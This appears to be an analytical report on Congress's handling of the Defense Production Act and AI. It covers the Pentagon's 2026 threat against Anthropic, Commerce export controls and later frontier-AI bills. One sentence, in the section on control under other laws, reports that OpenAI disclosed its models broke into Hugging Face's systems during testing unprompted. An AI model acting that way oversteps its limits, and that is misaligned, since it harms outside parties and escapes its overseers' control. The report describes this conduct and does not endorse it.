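Lack of floor time is a weaker explanation, at least in the House. The House allowed 40 minutes of debate on H.R. 6500 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds vote, and it could have used the same procedure for the committee's unanimous DPA bill. The Senate was further behind. By 1 September 2026, its Appropriations Committee had not reported any of the 12 annual spending bills. The Senate's backlog helps explain why the DPA had to be attached to other bills, but not why the extensions were short, since a five-year renewal takes no longer to vote on than a ten-week one.

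The act's dependence on funding bills best explains its expiry dates. The 2025 lapse began and ended with the shutdown, and the act's expiry dates of 30 January and 11 December 2026 were both days when temporary funding was due to run out. Defense production needs alone would not lead Congress to renew the act for 72 days. Congress has historically renewed it most often through separate bills, according to the Congressional Research Service, but every renewal since 2018 has been part of a defense or funding bill. The longest recent extension, in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, was the only one that came from a committee of jurisdiction.

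A temporary funding law is a poor place to change section 705, because its managers try to keep disputes out. Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who managed H.R. 6500 in the House, promised that it had "no poison pills and no partisan riders". Yet the final bill stopped the White House budget office from putting a new rule on federal grants into effect before 11 December. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, had objected that an earlier House version left the rule alone, and Republicans needed Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate.

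The AI objectors could have asked for a similar sentence about section 705, but they were in a weak position to get it. The President they had opposed had left office, and most of them belonged to the party of his successor, who was using the DPA for minerals and energy. They had a better reason to bargain in 2024, when the reporting requirement was in force and Republicans had enough senators to block a bill, but the act was not due to expire until 2025.

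The expiry date therefore gained the objectors nothing directly, and Congress extended section 705 three times without changing its wording. It may still help them indirectly if the House's renewal becomes part of a year-end deal and keeps the committee's narrower test for demanding information. Meanwhile, a future President could cite the unchanged extensions to argue that Congress knew how Biden had used section 705 and renewed it anyway. Courts sometimes treat renewal as approval of an agency's settled reading of a law, but that principle would be hard to apply here because Trump had revoked the requirement before any of the three votes.

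## Whether members objected to the power or to the president using it

On 24 February 2026, 13 months after Trump revoked Biden's order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He proposed to use the act more forcefully than Biden had. Republicans who had objected to Biden's order because they thought presidents should not stretch an emergency law had at least as much reason to object again. Democrats who had defended Biden had to decide whether they minded a broad reading of the act when Trump's officials relied on it.

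### What the Pentagon wanted

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*. Claude was the only AI model in the military's most sensitive systems. The contract ruled out using it for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but that in January Hegseth directed that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

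Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until that Friday to back down on AI safeguards. If he refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties with the company and declare it a "supply chain risk", or invoke the DPA to make it tailor its model to the military's needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). The "supply chain risk" label would require many other companies that work with the Pentagon to certify that they did not use Claude in their work. A senior defense official told Axios that the Pentagon would use the DPA to force Anthropic to adapt the model without any safeguards.

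The Pentagon's public position was milder. On 26 February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, and only wanted to use the model "for all lawful purposes". In the post, as quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Furious as Anthropic Refuses to Bend to Pentagon’s AI Demands*, he threatened to end the partnership and apply the label but did not mention the DPA.

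Amodei refused the same day. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label (AP's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The Pentagon formally notified lawmakers about a week later (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). Amodei said the company would go to court, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

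Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reported on 2 March that the Pentagon never invoked the DPA. Members were therefore reacting to a threat that lasted three days, whereas Biden's reporting requirement had been in force for over a year when Trump revoked it.

### A power to compel, where Biden had a power to ask

Hegseth probably had Title I in mind. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called moving from Title VII, which Biden used, to Title I "an enormous escalation". Biden's survey required companies that received it to describe their models and tests, whereas a Title I order might require a company to supply a product on the government's terms, with criminal penalties for refusing.

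Agencies routinely use Title I to have their orders, including orders for software, filled first, and Anthropic was not disputing that. The title also gives the President powers to impose a contract and to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the President considers necessary. Those powers are less tested, and the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

Rozenshtein distinguished two demands the Pentagon might have made. One was for the existing Claude without the contract's restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same model on different terms, and that the Act's wording on conditions let it set those terms. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of its service and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject an order for something it does not supply,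 unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording on allocation arguably favored the government.

The other possible demand was for Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the safeguards from the model itself. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the act does not clearly say that the President can make a company invent one. The government could reply that the act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. Retraining would also raise an unsettled free speech question, because a court might treat a developer's training choices as editorial ones. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, said nobody had ever used the act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe or to dictate its terms of service, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic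 ultimatum* (2026).

Chilson warned in 2024 that Biden's executive order would become a precedent for presidential control of the economy, and he was partly right. Rozenshtein thought the order had made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Defense Production Act did not apply to AI at all. But agencies were already ordering software under Title I, so Hegseth could have made his threat even if Biden had never signed the order.

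### What the earlier objectors did

Rounds told reporters in January 2024 that there was no national emergency on AI. In February 2026 he called the dispute over Claude "a very serious issue" and said he wanted the military to have the tools it needed but recognized the companies' concerns. "Where it ends up yet, I don't know," he told Chalfant. After the Pentagon formally applied the label, he declined to comment until he had a full briefing, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry*. Rounds had been mild about Biden too, so his caution in 2026 was less of a reversal than it would have been for Mace.

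Cruz and Thune had planned to change the DPA because of Biden's order. Neither is known to have commented on Hegseth's threat to use it. Mace had called Biden's use of the DPA illegal, but it is unclear whether she took a position on Hegseth's threat.

Members' silence is weak evidence that they approved, because the deadline was only three days away when the news broke, and the Pentagon then punished Anthropic by other means, which left no DPA order to oppose. Some Republicans preferred to object in private. Senate Armed Services Committee chairman Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Mitch McConnell of Kentucky joined the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons in signing an unpublished letter that urged both sides to settle and asked the Pentagon to extend its deadline, which it did not do. In public, Wicker said he thought the parties would resolve the matter and that there were "other sources"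 if Anthropic did not want the business.

Still, Cruz had needed little prompting under Biden, filing dozens of amendments to one AI bill. A majority party can get a cabinet secretary's attention more easily than a minority, but it also has more reason not to embarrass him.

### Who did speak

Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the most outspoken Republican. He called the Pentagon's public quarrel with Anthropic "sophomoric" and thought Congress needed to weigh in on a tool that could result in mass surveillance, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). Neither remark was about the DPA. Brian Mast of Florida, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told NOTUS that he wanted every American AI company in the government's "toolbox". Tommy Tuberville of Alabama told Chalfant that the benefits of AI should outweigh calls to restrict it.

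Two Democrats did make an argument about the act itself. Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, the senior Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee and its national security subcommittee, said that Congress had passed the DPA to mobilize the country's resources in emergencies and protect national security, not for what Trump and Hegseth planned (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*). Their argument was much like Mace's 2024 objection to Biden's use of the act. Neither Warren nor Kim is known to have made it about Biden's order.

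Warren wrote to Hegseth again on 23 March to ask whether his department was "weaponizing bipartisan national security statutes" against an American company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Warren Presses Hegseth on Anthropic Dispute*. By then her main subject was the supply-chain label. Rozenshtein had pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because a DPA order would imply that the military could not do without Claude, while the label implied that Claude was a danger.

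Most other Democrats objected to what the Pentagon might do with the technology. Mark Kelly of Arizona accused the Pentagon of trying to "strong-arm" Anthropic into helping it watch American citizens. Gary Peters of Michigan said the administration was trying to break a contract it had signed. In his office's *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), Sen. Chris Coons argued that the label would weaken free enterprise and called Anthropic's two limits commonsense policies. Angus King, the Maine independent who had signed the 2024 letter on extreme risks from AI, told Chalfant that the technology could "turn us into a police state".

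These members could have held the same view whichever law Hegseth had threatened to use. Their position is consistent with support for Biden's order, since both favor safeguards on powerful models, but it is weak evidence of how broadly they think a president may read the DPA.

### Liccardo's amendment

The House Financial Services Committee met to consider the DPA Modernization Act on 4 March, five days after Hegseth's deadline. The meeting gave members a chance to amend the law he had threatened to use.

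Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, offered an amendment to bar agencies from retaliating against developers of "high-risk technologies", such as AI, who limit the use of their products to reduce risks to US citizens. He said in his office's *Silicon Valley Legislator Previews Congressional Action in Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute* (2026) that agencies should not use the supply-chain label or "DPA mandates" to punish such companies. In committee, he said the government had every right to ignore Anthropic's advice or buy from a competitor, but that it was punishing the company for having asked for limits (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo). He also told his colleagues that the Pentagon had "invoked" the act, though it had only threatened to do so.

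The amendment failed by 16 votes to 25. Davidson, the bill's author, told the committee that the amendment was "out of place" in legislation that was usually bipartisan, and that the House had not yet worked out what to do about AI. The chair, French Hill of Arkansas, said the DPA "should be trying to manage scarcity". He worried about undercutting government authority in general, and did not think that buying a product for a use some people disliked amounted to retaliation. Nextgov reported that both men wanted to keep working with Democrats on AI policy.

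Hill's remark about scarcity is close to what Chilson and Thierer had told Mace's subcommittee. It could count against Hegseth too, because his dispute with Anthropic was over contract terms, not a shortage, though the lack of any other model on classified systems was a kind of scarcity. Davidson's argument is harder to reconcile with what Republicans said in 2024, which was that the President had to wait because Congress had not decided what to do about AI. Davidson gave the same indecision as a reason to leave the President's powers as they were.

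The vote on Liccardo's amendment is limited evidence of members' views on using the DPA against Anthropic. The committee took recorded votes on seven Democratic amendments to four bills that day, and each got 16 or 17 votes, according to the committee record in POPVOX's *Markup of Various Measures* (2026). Republicans were evidently voting down whatever Democrats proposed. A member could also have opposed Liccardo's amendment without wanting the Pentagon to use the DPA on Anthropic, since the amendment also covered blacklisting.

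The committee then approved the whole bill 41-0, so all 16 supporters of the amendment must have voted for it. Liccardo praised the bill for limiting Title I to declared national emergencies. The Congressional Research Service also describes the bill's emergency conditions as limits on Title I in general. On that reading, the government would have needed a declared emergency to issue an order to Anthropic. But the bill's text attaches the conditions to controls on the civilian market. If they apply only to those controls, the Pentagon could still have ordered Anthropic to accept a military contract without a declared emergency.

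### Control under other laws

In June 2026 Trump signed his order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to major models before release. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

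The Commerce Department imposed the export controls after Amazon researchers found a possible way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that models already on the market posed the same risks. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first eased the controls for a list of trusted organizations, and the department lifted them on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

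The department's authority over exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Unlike most of the DPA, that law has no expiry date for members to bargain over. It is also hard to apply to AI. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, asks what counts as an export when the model stays in the United States and customers abroad use it over the internet.

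McMorris Rodgers had feared that Biden's reporting requirement would lead to an approval process. For about two weeks in June 2026, a Republican administration ran something much closer to an approval process than Biden's requirement had been. Lutnick then told Anthropic in a letter that it would no longer need a license for the organizations on his list.

This time Jay Obernolte, who had asked Raimondo in 2024 why a wartime law should apply to AI companies, did respond. He signed a letter to Lutnick asking for information about the controls. Another Republican, Scott Franklin of Florida, and the Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu also signed, according to Liccardo's office. Obernolte is the clearest example of a member who questioned the Commerce Department's use of an old law on AI companies under both presidents, though he is not known to have objected publicly to the DPA threat.

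On 3 August Senate Democrats Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Coons and Kelly asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, its legal authority and the standards it applied. They called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and said it could push customers toward Chinese models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). They still wanted the government to be involved. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during testing without being told to, and the senators wrote that the government "cannot be passive" about such capabilities.

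Their letter resembles the one that Republican attorneys general sent Raimondo in February 2024. In both, the signers asked a department to explain what it was doing and on what authority. But a letter requires little of its signers, and neither letter took any power away from the department.

### What members were willing to enact

In September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026), Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, told reporters the same day that "Congress has a job to do," though he wanted a light touch. He was working with Cruz to reintroduce his bill with Amy Klobuchar.

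In 2023, the bill was mostly about how organizations used AI. It would now require developers to report serious risks from frontier models and plan how to deal with them, but testing before release would be optional. Maria Cantwell wanted to let the Commerce Department write binding rules on AI. Thune worried that this could give the executive branch too much power (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

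Thune's worry is the best evidence that at least one member who objected in 2024 meant what he said about executive power. Trump's Commerce Secretary would have been the first official to write rules under Cantwell's proposal. Thune may also have been thinking of later presidents, or of the burden on companies, but he was willing to impose a reporting requirement at the same time. Cruz's part in the talks suggests that he too could accept one if Congress wrote it, although helping to reintroduce a bill would not commit him to voting for it. The two had not reintroduced it by 23 September.

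A House Republican had already introduced a bill in June to make developers of advanced AI report serious safety failures and cybersecurity breaches to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Obernolte was the lead Republican on the FRONTIER Act, which was probably the bill on audits and transparency that he had introduced with Lori Trahan.

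By 4 December members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, which Biden's order never did. Schiff, who had signed the August letter about the lack of clear policy, proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but it was only a discussion draft and had one Republican backer. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and it is unclear whether Obernolte supported the revision. The proposals show that some members, mostly Democrats, would accept far more than reporting if Congress enacted it, but not that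 a majority would.

### The same objections under two presidents

Someone in Congress raised most of the old objections again in 2026, but rarely the same person:

| Objection | Members who raised it against Biden's order | How it applied in 2026 | Members who raised it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DPA is for production | Mace, Burchett, Obernolte (R) | The Pentagon wanted a product, but the dispute was over its terms of use | Warren, Kim (D) |
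| There was no emergency | Mace, Rounds (R) | Title I does not require an emergency for an order to accept a contract | Warren and Kim (D) said the act was for emergencies; Liccardo (D) wanted to limit Title I to them |
| The reasoning has no limit | Mace (R) | A president who could rewrite one supplier's terms could rewrite others' | Liccardo (D), who warned of a power to "commandeer the private sector" |
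| The President bypassed Congress | Mace, Timmons, Burlison, Rounds (R) | Congress had set no clear limits on military AI or on the release of models | Tillis, Thune (R) and Slotkin, Casar (D) said Congress should act or had failed to |
| The government could not protect the data | Mace (R) | The military already used Claude on classified systems | None known |
| Reporting would become permission | McMorris Rodgers (R) | Export controls made Anthropic get a license for foreign users | Obernolte, Franklin (R), Liccardo, Lieu and five Democratic senators questioned the controls |

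Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told Axios that the dispute arose because Congress had set no clear limits on AI in lethal weapons. Greg Casar of Texas, who chaired the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the dispute a "flashing red siren" (Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Flashing Red Siren… Congress Must Act*). Connolly had also blamed Congress in 2024, but he concluded that the President therefore had to act, while Democrats in 2026 concluded that Congress had to.

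A Republican who attacked Biden's order but kept quiet about Hegseth's threat could have been consistent. If the DPA is meant to supply the military, an order for software that the military uses every day is closer to that purpose than a questionnaire about safety tests. Anthropic had also chosen to sell to the Pentagon, whereas Biden's requirement covered companies that had never done so. And a member might have agreed with Hegseth that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

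Democrats could also fairly distinguish between Biden asking companies to describe their safeguards and Hegseth wanting to remove some. A member can support using the DPA to learn about dangerous models without having to support using it to make a model less restricted.

These distinctions are a better answer to the objection about production than to the one about bypassing Congress. Burlison had objected to rules made by people who had never run for office, but no elected legislature had approved the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy either. It would be odd to object more to an unauthorized demand for reports than to an unauthorized demand for the product. A Republican could answer that Title I plainly authorizes orders to suppliers, while section 705 does not plainly authorize safety reports. That argument supports a priority order, and perhaps an order to supply Claude on different terms,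 but it would be a stretch to apply it to forced retraining.

Party explains much of who complained and how loudly, but not all of it. Obernolte questioned the Commerce Department under both presidents. While his own party held the White House, Thune supported a duty to report but resisted giving the department rulemaking power. There is too little evidence to say whether Cruz, Rounds and Mace had objected to the power or to Biden using it.
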